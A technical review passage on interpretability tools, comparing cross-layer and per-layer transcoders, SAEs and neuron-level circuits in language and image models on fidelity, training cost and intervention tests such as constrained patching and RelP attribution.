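The review that Lindsey and colleagues introduce includes a broader comparison by researchers from several organisations. The researchers trained many versions of CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 and repeated part of the work on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. They compared each version's replacement score with its L0, because a transcoder can always explain more by using more features.

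CLTs generally scored better than PLTs, even when both had the same number of parameters. Their advantage was clearest at the sparsity researchers want for circuits, at most a few hundred active features per token. The team described PLTs as "not dramatically worse". Because the replacement score favours short paths, this moderate lead may overstate how much more of the computation CLTs capture.

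Other choices, such as the activation function, mattered less. The team tried plain ReLU, the JumpReLU that Anthropic uses, and TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. JumpReLU did slightly better than the others in CLTs, but it needs more tuning because its settings interact. TopK lets researchers choose the sparsity directly, although many of its features may stop activating during training.

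Researchers can get a graph with few nodes by training a very sparse transcoder, or by training a less sparse one and pruning its graph afterwards. The team found that combining the two methods worked best, with five to ten times as many active features in training as they wanted in the final graph.

Some of the variants were attempts to get the benefits of a CLT more cheaply. A skip transcoder is a PLT with an added matrix S that acts directly on the MLP's input:

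TC(x) = Dz + Sx + c.

The skip matrix adds only as many parameters as d/2 features would, where d is the width of the residual stream. It also makes a PLT resemble a CLT. Suppose a feature in layer 3 writes the vector v. The residual stream carries v to layer 4, where the skip matrix S₄ adds S₄v to the predicted MLP output without any new feature becoming active. In layer 5, the skip matrix acts on both v and S₄v, and so on. The feature in layer 3 therefore has an indirect decoder vector for every later layer.

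Skip transcoders reconstructed the MLPs more accurately at the same sparsity, but on GPT-2 this did not improve the replacement score. The team suspects that the skip matrix also passes on errors from earlier layers. For example, if 70% of what it carries comes from features and 30% from earlier errors, all of it helps reduce the reconstruction error, but only the 70% counts toward the replacement score. On Llama, skip connections seemed to help somewhat, though less than switching to a CLT.

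In an incremental CLT, each feature has an encoder and a decoder in every layer. Its activation at each layer is the sum of what its encoders have detected up to that layer. This design can run with no more arithmetic than PLTs with the same total number of features. It performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, and with a skip connection it did about as well as a CLT of equal size. The team was still working out why combining the incremental design with a skip connection helped when neither did much alone. Another variant shared one decoder vector across all the layers a feature writes to, with a separate scale and offset for each layer, and did no better than the incremental design.

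In an experiment with a GPT-2 skip transcoder, training the replacement model directly on its predictions improved the KL divergence but lowered the replacement score. The share of unexplained variance barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23, so the extra training made the outputs more accurate without improving our understanding of the individual MLPs.

The CLT's lead does not hold everywhere. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested both tools on the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. They replaced the MLPs with a CLT or with PLTs and measured how often CLIP still chose the right label. With every MLP replaced at every position, the results for one version of CLIP were:

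| Image dataset | Original model | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 53.9% | 51.1% |
| COCO | 43.1% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |

The CLT was slightly worse each time, but it was slightly better on all three datasets when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the last five MLPs. It was also slightly better when they replaced every MLP but only at the position CLIP uses to summarise the image. They conclude that the two tools behave very similarly as replacements, and they prefer CLTs because a CLT's decoders show how much each earlier layer contributed to a later one.

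This kind of accuracy measures how closely outputs match, so it can't establish which transcoder gives better circuits. But it is evidence against the idea that a transcoder needs to cross layers to imitate a whole network well.

### Crowding into the early layers

The XOR network showed that CLT training can favour moving a later step into the first layer. If this happens in language models too, a CLT's active features should be concentrated in the early layers. The researchers who built the XOR network looked for this in GPT-2-small, using 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of web text. They set the sparsity so that 12 to 15 features were active per layer on average.

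In their CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. To check whether this was a property of GPT-2, they trained PLTs on the same data with the losses of all layers added together, as in a CLT. The PLTs had a similar number of active features in every layer.

This pattern is not necessarily a fault, because it can arise even when the CLT skips no step that produces something new. Suppose ten features are present from layer 0 onwards, and each later MLP strengthens all the features present so far and adds one new feature. The PLTs would have 10 active features in layer 0, 11 in layer 1, 12 in layer 2 and so on. A CLT that represents each feature once, where it first appears, would have 10 in layer 0 and 1 in each later layer, a ratio of ten to one.

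The researchers also examined which layers the influence in attribution graphs comes from. They used public transcoders for Google's open model Gemma 2 2B on memorised passages, prompts they had written, and random sentences from the internet. They report using 60 prompts in their description but 45 in the caption of their plot. Starting from layer 0, they added up the positive edges that contribute to the model's top prediction. In the PLT graphs, the total rose steadily with depth, so all the layers contributed. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

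That is stronger evidence than the uneven L0, and the difference is so large that the discrepancy over the number of prompts hardly matters. If Gemma computes anything new in its later layers, the features there should contribute something to the prediction. But the difference may come partly from how separate teams trained the transcoders.

Other CLTs show different patterns. In the review by Lindsey and colleagues, researchers who trained CLTs with a version of TopK report that the number of active features generally rose with depth, then fell sharply in the last few layers. The difference may come from how each group weighted the layers. In many models, later MLPs write larger vectors, so their errors dominate an ordinary squared loss and training leads to more active features for those layers. The researchers who obtained the GPT-2 result rescaled the outputs so that every layer counted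 equally, which would remove this bias towards later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues found that some features in their CLTs write mainly to one or a few layers, others write to every layer up to the last, and most fall in between. In CLIP, most of the CLT's reconstruction at ordinary image positions came from features in the same layer as the MLP, but at the summary position several early layers contributed as much as that layer or more. A single CLT can evidently behave much like a set of PLTs at some positions and draw heavily on early layers at others.

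The sizes of the weights also don't show how a tool uses its layers. Demou and colleagues found that a crosscoder's decoder vectors can be spread evenly over the layers even when each feature's activation depends on only one or two layers. For a CLT, it is more relevant to measure how much each layer's features contribute on actual prompts, as in the Gemma and CLIP experiments.

### What a CLT costs to train

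Crossing layers is expensive because of the decoders. In a PLT, a feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector. In a CLT for a model with n layers, a feature in the first layer has n decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one, so the average is (n + 1)/2. For the same number of features, a CLT therefore has

(1 + (n + 1)/2) / 2 = (n + 3)/4

times as many parameters as a set of PLTs. This comes to about 7 times for a model with 26 layers and about 21 times for one with 80.

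Ameisen and colleagues give estimates for two open Gemma models. They assume that the graphics processors, Nvidia H100s, run at half their maximum speed.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| CLT features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Estimated H100-hours | 210 | 3,844 |
| CLT parameters compared with PLTs | about 7 times | about 11 times |

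Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. By that rule, these estimates imply that the smaller model's CLT has about 60 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the model itself. The larger model's CLT has nearly 400 billion, about forty times as many as its model.

Training such a CLT takes a lot of memory. In the wider comparison, each parameter took two bytes. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, and each of those generally needed four bytes to keep training stable. For 60 billion parameters, this adds up to about 600 gigabytes, or eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each, before counting anything else that training has to store. Dropping one of the averages worked to some extent, and in some cases so did storing them in a single byte.

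PLTs need less memory at any one time than a CLT, because researchers can train them one layer at a time, whereas all of a CLT's layers must be trained together. If a CLT is too big for one machine, the processors must exchange their partial predictions for every layer at each training step. Ameisen and colleagues found that each processor does the same amount of arithmetic as with PLTs, but the amount of data it sends is multiplied by the number of layers in the model. Slow connections between machines can therefore make training take much longer than the arithmetic alone.

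The training data also take up a lot of storage. Training transcoders requires the input and output of each MLP. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, so each token of text produces 2 × 16 × 2,048 = 65,536 numbers. At two bytes per number, a billion tokens fill about 131 terabytes, consistent with the team's reported figure of more than 130. Moving that much data out of a cloud service is expensive, so the processors have to be in the same place as the storage.

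Researchers can avoid storing all the activations by running the language model during training and keeping only a buffer of activations from recent tokens. Activations for a million tokens take up about 131 gigabytes. With a buffer, however, neighbouring tokens from the same text appear close together in training instead of in random order. Ameisen and colleagues found that skipping the shuffling made their CLTs significantly worse. The team working on GPT-2 and Llama found that it made training less stable but had little effect on the final result, and they suggest that large batches make shuffling less important. If they are right, a small group can avoid most of the storage.

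### Equal budgets and cheaper designs

Comparing CLTs and PLTs with the same number of features favours CLTs, because they have many more parameters. The compute needed to train a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B could instead train PLTs with about 14.5 million. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others. They attribute this to CLTs needing far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires.

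The comparison at equal parameters on GPT-2 and Llama supports this, because training compute normally grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Both groups found a moderate advantage. Neither budget includes the time researchers spend getting a CLT to train well, or the runs they discard while looking for good settings. There may be many such runs with JumpReLU, because the strength of the sparsity penalty, the constant inside the tanh and the learning rate all affect one another.

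The most promising way to reduce training computation is to exploit the sparsity of the activations. Ordinary training multiplies every feature's activation by its decoder vectors, even though almost all the activations are zero. Sparse kernels are specialised programs that load only the active features' vectors. In one speed test with 524,288 features, of which 128 were active, this reduced the number of multiplications by a factor of 4,096. The speedup is smaller because fetching vectors from memory takes most of the running time. The encoder must also still check every feature to find which are active.

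These savings benefit CLTs more than PLTs, because decoders make up most of a CLT. If the decoder arithmetic became negligible, a CLT would need about as much computation as PLTs with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels and better communication could in principle reduce a CLT's arithmetic by a factor of up to n/2, or 13 for a model with 26 layers. The decoders would still take up as much memory.

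A CLT with fewer parameters would need less memory. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that all features in a layer could share one linear map Mₖ to each later layer k. Each feature would then have a single decoder vector v, and its effect on layer k would be Mₖv. Demou and colleagues have tried a related idea on crosscoders, building the encoder and decoder from a small number of shared components. Nobody has yet shown that either idea preserves the advantage of a full CLT.

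Researchers could more easily decide which connections to remove if they knew what the connections did. Lindsey and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking why cross-layer connections help and what they "correspond to in the underlying model". If the connections mostly merge repeated copies of the same feature, a map shared across features might be enough, since copying works similarly for many features. If they capture cross-layer superposition, each feature may need its own set of decoder vectors.

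Training time also looks smaller when divided among all the uses of the trained transcoder. In 2025, the review counted more than 7,000 attribution graphs on the public website Neuronpedia, across several models. If a single CLT for Gemma 2 2B had been used for all of them, the 210 hours of processor time spent training it would come to less than two minutes per graph.

Tracing the graphs also takes processor time. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* traced 2,400 graphs for its main results on the Qwen models, which took about 160 hours on Nvidia's H200 processors, or four minutes per graph. So one large study can use almost as much processor time as training a CLT for a small model. A graph for FLUX took about 40 minutes on an H100, mainly because the image features have so many active predecessors at different positions.

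For some models, researchers can use published transcoders instead of training their own. The circuit-tracer team released several trained CLTs in 2025, including one for Gemma 2 2B, and EleutherAI published code for training others. Public PLTs are available for larger models, including Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and for Gemma 3. Researchers tracing circuits in a larger open model may well use PLTs simply because trained ones already exist.

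## Tests by intervention

The scores in the last section compare a transcoder with the model without changing either. To test whether the model works as a graph describes, researchers change a feature inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. Šekrst and Geld regard a graph that hasn't been tested this way as only a hypothesis about the path from input to output.

Suppose a feature has activation a and decoder vector d. To multiply its activation by M, a researcher adds (M − 1)ad to the original MLP's output and lets the rest of the original model run. Setting M to 0 removes the feature, and setting M to −1 reverses it. The researcher then looks at the model's next-token probabilities, or uses the transcoder's encoders to measure how later features changed.

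Removing a PLT feature is simple because it writes to a single MLP output, but a CLT feature writes to many, so it is harder to remove properly.

### Counting one effect twice

In the earlier network, layer 1 writes one unit of a direction v, layer 2 reads v and writes one more unit, and a feature T in layer 3 reads both units. The CLT represents this with one feature, A, that writes v to both layers.

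Subtracting v from each MLP output as the model runs, the obvious way to remove A, overcorrects. After the first subtraction, layer 2 has nothing to amplify and writes nothing, so subtracting v there as well makes T read −1 instead of 0. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this double counting could become quite large over many layers.

They avoid it with constrained patching. They run the model normally and record its MLP outputs. They then choose a range of layers, change the recorded outputs in that range, and hold the MLPs there at the changed values. After the last layer in the range, the model runs freely again. If the range covers layers 1 and 2, both outputs become 1 − 1 = 0 and T reads 0, as the graph predicts.

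The table shows what T reads in this network and in the version described earlier, where layer 2 writes its unit of v from the token without using layer 1's output.

| Procedure | Layer 2 amplifies layer 1 | The layers work in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract v at both layers as the model runs | −1 | 0 |
| Constrained patching of layers 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained patching of layer 1 only | 0 | 1 |

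Patching both layers gives the same result in both networks, so we can't use it to determine whether the CLT has merged two steps. We can determine this by patching only layer 1, because layer 2's output can then change in response.

The choice of range therefore matters. If a researcher patches layers 1 to 5, a feature in layer 3 may change, but the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 cannot react. A range covering the whole model would fix every MLP, so the experiment would not test how the model responds. A short range leaves out part of what the feature writes.

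Iterative patching lets changes spread within the range. After changing one feature, the researcher uses the CLT to recompute the later features in the range and writes their new values too. This captures more of the feature's effect, but only as the CLT computes it, so the method cannot show where the CLT and the model differ inside the range. Errors can also build up as the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the stream. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing graphs. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library offers both methods but defaults to iterative patching.

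### Which predictions can fail

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes some token. If a researcher suppresses A, B will almost certainly fall, because suppressing A removes its decoder vectors from the stream that B reads. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention patterns in these experiments, so the drop in B comes from the same fixed weights as the edge from A to B. They write that one gets this effect "for free", and that it is guaranteed if the patched range ends at B's layer. The drop therefore does little to confirm the edge, since two made-up features with overlapping vectors would pass the same test.

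The fall in C is a real test, provided the range ends early enough for the original MLPs to respond to the change in B. If the model does not use B's direction as the graph describes, C may not change. But if A also has a direct edge to C, part of C's fall is automatic too, and the test is whether C falls by more than that edge alone predicts.

Ameisen and colleagues tested a chain of features on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for each word excite features for its initial, which excite features for "DA" and then for the whole acronym. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial, a nearly automatic result. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also suppressed the later "DA" features, which supports the longer chain.

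An intervention can have the expected knock-on effect for the wrong reason. In the XOR network, the CLT's memorising feature for the input (1, −1, −1, 1) writes the intermediate values e and h to layer 0 and the answer i to layer 1. If we remove the feature's output from both layers, the answer becomes false. The answer also becomes false if we remove the output only from layer 0, because the original neuron in layer 1 then receives nothing from e and h. Either result could be mistaken for evidence of the CLT's edge from the feature to the answer, but after the second change the CLT itself would still answer true, because the feature still writes i to layer 1. To find the missing step, we have to make the same partial change in the CLT and compare the results.

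### How well CLT graphs predict effects

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They used constrained patching to remove each feature in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence over all paths in the graph best predicted the size of this change, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation.

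They also measured how much removing one feature changed each later feature, and compared this with the influence between the two in the graph. For each removal, they patched the feature's own layer and the next two. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72 on average. It is 1 if the graph ranks the effects by size perfectly and around 0 if its ranking is no better than chance. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no actual effect, or the reverse.

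This is good evidence that the graphs contain information about the original model, but the test is lenient. The comparison uses absolute values, so it doesn't penalize a graph for predicting excitation where the model has inhibition. It also includes direct effects, which are almost certain to agree, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone could be lower.

In a third, more demanding test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, with attention frozen in both, and compared how the internal vectors changed in later layers. They tried adding random directions and the encoder vectors of features, but consider changes to an upstream feature the most realistic.

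One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with responses that have about the same length but point about 37 degrees apart. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length.

The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes of the changes were less accurate than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is responsible. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream larger also makes normalisation divide by a larger number, which dampens the change. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the number from before the change, so it lacks this dampening.

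Larger CLTs matched the direction of the model's responses slightly less well and made worse errors in their size, even though larger CLTs have lower reconstruction error and better replacement scores. Improving those measures therefore does not necessarily make a CLT respond more like the model.

These results are hard to reconcile with the successful interventions in the case studies, but the predictions tested there were easier. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether other groups became more or less active. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They acknowledge that a graph gives much more detailed predictions than the ones they tested, and that predictions many layers downstream are much less reliable than those a few layers away.

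Researchers can also change the model's weights. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does this with MEMIT, a method for rewriting facts stored in MLPs, and then builds graphs of the edited model with the CLT trained on the original. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. The error nodes now accounted for what the CLT could no longer explain. Showing this gap is better than giving an outdated explanation that looks complete, but it means that a CLT cannot fully describe an edit made after its training.

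### The same tests on per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both CLTs and PLTs in their 18-layer model and found no clear advantage for CLTs, although one would be expected if writing to several layers made a substitute more faithful. The directions of the responses matched the original about equally well with either tool. The PLTs had lower normalised error one layer after the change, but in the largest PLT models, errors then grew slightly faster over several layers. The researchers suggest that CLTs may benefit here from shorter paths, which have fewer places for errors to enter.

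So crossing layers may help predict distant effects but make predictions of nearby effects somewhat less accurate. This result supports CLTs much less strongly than their large lead in replacement score does, and it comes from a single model. It does not fit the idea that crossing layers is what makes a circuit faithful to the network.

Mazur and colleagues tested PLT graphs on the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. For each of 86 graphs, they removed each of the 30 most influential features in turn and measured the change in the other 29. They did this in the original model because a local replacement model would match its own graph by definition. The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain image features and 0.55 for those that explain text features. These results are close to the 0.72 for CLTs.

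The test was harder because attention could respond to the change instead of being frozen, but easier because a PLT feature writes to only one layer, so there was no range of layers to choose. The 86 graphs came from the researchers' own case studies, so they are not a random sample. Individual correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.90.

The lower figure for text came mainly from weak and moderate effects, where pairs with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold in their actual effect. The Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to large effects, averaged 0.77 for image graphs and 0.74 for text graphs. The graphs are therefore more reliable for the strongest connections than for the rest.

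### SAE features near a cutoff

SAE graphs have an additional problem if the SAE uses TopK, because a small intervention can change which features are active. Suppose the SAE keeps the two strongest features, and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. The third is inactive, but if an intervention raises its score by 0.2, it replaces the second. The second feature's activation drops from 3 to 0, and the third's jumps from 0 to 3.1. An ordinary attribution graph does not capture this swap, because it includes only the features that were active before the intervention.

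Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested the effect of removing one feature in five public pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. The removal changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that switched on or off accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the total squared change.

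Li then compared two ways of predicting the next layer's activations. The ordinary graph had a median error of 0.739 on one pair from Pythia-70M. On this scale, 0 is an exact prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Using the same gradients to update the scores of all the features, and then applying the cutoff again, reduced the error to 0.121.

Li wrote both sets of predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The ordinary graph predicted the change in this preference more accurately, even though it predicted the features less accurately. The features that switch on and off add up to a larger change than the change in the model's own activations, so part of the jump in the features is an artefact of the SAE's cutoff.

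Researchers who read features after an intervention may therefore be measuring their tool as well as the model. Checking the model's output avoids this problem. The effect was small in two SAEs with plain ReLU, where features crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the change. Marks and colleagues also used ReLU, so Li's result is not a strong objection to their circuits.

### Why researchers push so hard

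Removing a feature often has little effect on the output, even when the feature has an important role in the graph. Researchers therefore reverse features or multiply them by large numbers. In the "DAG" example, reversing the single feature for "A as the second letter" barely affected the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues had to multiply it by −5 to see an effect. The group for "D as the first letter" contains six features, so a smaller change to each was enough.

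Hanna and colleagues used even larger factors when they asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the CLT's "Texas" features by −4, set the "California" features to 10 times their value on a matching prompt about Oakland, and applied constrained patching to layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

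Part of the explanation is that the known features carry only some of the relevant information. Suppose the "Texas" features supply 40% of a signal, and error nodes and overlooked features supply the other 60%. Removing the known features leaves 60% of the signal, reversing them leaves 20%, and multiplying them by −1.5 cancels it. Constrained patching may add to the problem by leaving out what a feature writes beyond the chosen range.

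An intervention may need a large scaling factor because the graph exaggerates the feature's importance. A strong enough push towards "California" might produce "Sacramento" even if the model normally finds capitals in some other way. An intervention at ten times the usual strength therefore shows that a direction can control the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction at its normal strength.

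Comparing features chosen from the graph with features chosen in other ways helps to rule this out. Mazur and colleagues made this comparison while trying to stop FLUX from giving objects their usual colours when the prompt specified different ones. With the same intervention budget, features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than the target feature alone. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active together with the target. Using the graph therefore had a benefit beyond that of pushing strongly on any related feature.

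The researchers who built the XOR network often found steering with CLTs harder than they expected. They had hoped CLTs would be better suited to such interventions, because one CLT feature can stand for a whole chain of repeated features.

### Cutting the link between two layers

None of these methods directly tests whether a CLT should have merged two layers. The XOR network paper proposes testing this by cutting only the connection between the layers and checking whether the behaviour survives.

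In the network with A and T, one would hide layer 1's unit of v from layer 2 but leave it in the residual stream for T to read. If layer 2 amplifies layer 1, layer 2 writes nothing and T reads 1. If the layers work in parallel, layer 2 still writes its unit and T reads 2. Unlike patching layer 1, this leaves layer 1's direct contribution to T in place, so any drop in T must come from layer 2 no longer reading layer 1's output.

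The test is easy in the XOR network because every value has its own direction. In a language model, hiding one feature from a later MLP would also disturb other features with overlapping directions. A researcher would need to hide unrelated directions of the same size for comparison, and decide how to handle information that reaches the later MLP through attention.

The Copenhagen analogy would be a good test case, because the PLT and CLT graphs disagree about whether Denmark features strengthen later Copenhagen features. One could hide the Denmark features' output from the later MLPs and measure how much those MLPs still write in the Copenhagen directions. If they write much less than after hiding an unrelated direction, the model contains the interaction and the CLT has left it out. If they write about as much as before, the PLT graph is wrong about that step.

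## Circuits built from the network's own neurons

SAE circuits and transcoder circuits both depend on trained features. Udell claims that circuit research needs global approximations. This claim would be wrong if researchers could build small, faithful and readable circuits from the network's own neurons for ordinary behaviours in ordinary models. They would then need no learned approximation, whether of one layer or many.

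Neurons also have an advantage over trained features. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models), so a graph of all its neurons needs no error nodes. The analysis also doesn't replace the MLP with a substitute that might compute the same output in a different way. It is unclear whether circuits involve few enough neurons for a person to follow, and whether a person can tell what those neurons respond to.

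### Keeping only the strongest neurons

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders both substantially outperformed neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability in an 18-layer model. For the comparison, they set every neuron whose activation fell below a threshold to zero, and repeated this for a range of thresholds. Stronger activations were easier to interpret, so for attribution graphs they chose the threshold at which neurons scored about as well on interpretability as their smallest transcoders.

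This procedure tests whether the most active neurons can replace a whole MLP on any text. A circuit needs only the neurons that affect one behaviour, and those may not be the most active. The threshold can keep a neuron with an activation of 10 that has no effect on later layers and drop one with an activation of 0.5 that determines whether the model outputs "is" or "are". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not report the more direct comparison of running the same gradient-based tracing on all the neurons.

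### Which numbers count as neurons

Trained features had also done better in an earlier comparison. Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than SAE features to explain subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. However, they counted the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as neurons, rather than the outputs of its nonlinear function.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and writes in the direction (0.6, −0.8). It is one active unit inside the MLP, but it adds two numbers to the output, 1.2 and −1.6. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model that Arora and colleagues studied, a neuron can write to all 4,096 output coordinates, so a step that depends on one neuron can seem to involve thousands of units. When Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP instead of the output coordinates, their circuits became about 100 times smaller.

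### How RelP differs from a gradient

Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect, using relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) describe in *RelP*. RelP takes as little compute as attribution patching, but it replaces the derivative with a coefficient computed by treating each nonlinear step as multiplication by a number fixed at its value on the prompt.

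For example, Llama's MLPs use the function SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). RelP holds σ(x) fixed. It also fixes attention patterns and the number that normalisation divides by, as a local replacement model does. Llama's MLPs are gated, meaning each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from the residual stream. RelP's "half rule" halves the gradient through this product.

The difference is easiest to see in the inputs' total credit for an output, which is the sum of each input times its coefficient.

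| Step | Output | Total credit with gradients | Total credit with RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU at x = −1.28 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Product of 2 and 3 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| First entry of (3, 4) after dividing by its length | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

SiLU reaches its minimum at an input of about −1.28, where its slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit. In the product, the gradient counts the output twice, once for each factor. With normalisation, lengthening the whole vector does not change the result, so the credits sum to zero. RelP's credits add up to the output in each case. A language model repeats these steps in every layer, so the errors of plain gradients can build up.

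RelP does not solve every problem with gradients. For a plain ReLU, the fixed number is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, the same as its derivative. RelP would therefore still miss both inputs of the earlier AND neuron when neither is present.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the "John and Mary" example. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better on the other seven models they tried, though it helped less with attention outputs.

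They then repeated the Pythia-70M comparison with RelP and needed roughly as many SAE features and neurons as Marks and colleagues had, so better attribution alone did not remove the gap between features and neurons. The choice of which numbers to count as neurons probably matters more, but Llama 3.1 8B is also more than a hundred times larger than Pythia-70M, so the neuron result may not hold for very small models.

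### Neuron circuits in Llama

Arora and colleagues used the same agreement benchmark as Marks and colleagues. For each of four sentence types, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs with all neurons outside it mean-ablated. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This matched SAE circuits of similar size, although the SAE circuits could include error terms as nodes.

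They got a similar result without contrasting sentences, using zero as the baseline when estimating effects. This is closer to Udell's experiment, which had only single prompts. However, the neurons came from many examples of one behaviour, and the test still compared singular and plural verbs.

The results for edges are less encouraging. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges, too many for anyone to read, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. The pruned graphs of Ameisen and colleagues often have tens of thousands of edges too, so this problem is not specific to neurons. But having fewer nodes does not answer Udell's complaint, which was mainly about edges.

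If we leave out normalisation, neuron circuits in models with ungated MLPs, such as GPT-2, can have some fixed connections, as transcoder circuits do. In a gated MLP, the later neuron projects its input onto two directions and multiplies the results, so the earlier neuron's effect also depends on the rest of that input.

Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of them that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", much like the CLT features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

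This is good evidence that individual neurons can carry recognisable steps of a computation. But the six groups contain only about a tenth of the circuit's neurons, and the researchers selected them by hand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons inside trained transcoders. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. They count each gated neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative ones, because the two units respond to different input directions.

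They examined 13 public transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In most of them, neuron features formed a distinct cluster instead of shading gradually into the rest. Neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but were active far more often than other features. In Google's Gemma 3 models, two-thirds of the way through the network, the figures were:

| Model | Share of all features | Share of feature activations |
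|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The rise with model size is less certain than this table suggests. With the stricter cutoff of 0.7, neuron features account for an average of 48%, 53%, 43% and 55% of activations in the second half of each model. The share is still about half, but it does not increase steadily with model size. In the first half of each model, it is only 12% to 27%.

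Neuron features are also common in circuits. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers, they never made up more than about a third. Transcoder training in late layers therefore often recovers the network's existing neurons, though usually in a more selective form. For example, in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

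Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried replacing the MLPs with only their strongest neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, this at first produced a larger error than using the average output every time. Adding a learned linear map after each MLP improved the predictions enough to bring KL divergence below that of the transcoders, although much more variance remained unexplained than with the transcoders.

The comparison favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the linear maps partly to reduce KL divergence. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, transcoders also improved on this measure when trained for it. The linear map is also a learned approximation. Circuit tracing does not need it, because Arora and colleagues test their circuits in the original model, but a replacement model made from a few dozen neurons per layer seems to need some training.

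### What the other features are

If many transcoder features copy neurons, the case for using transcoders depends on the other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well the Jacobian of each group matches the MLP's. At a given token, a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term per active feature, so one can compute it for any subset of features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3. The features that copy neurons reached the same value alone, while the other features together reached only about 0.05.

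This suggests that the other features say little about how the MLP responds to small changes. But a low score does not make a feature meaningless. Suppose a concept activates n neurons, which read n perpendicular directions and write n others, all of length 1. If a transcoder represents the concept with one feature that reads the sum of the first set and writes the sum of the second, its alignment with the n neurons is

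n / (√n × n) = 1/√n.

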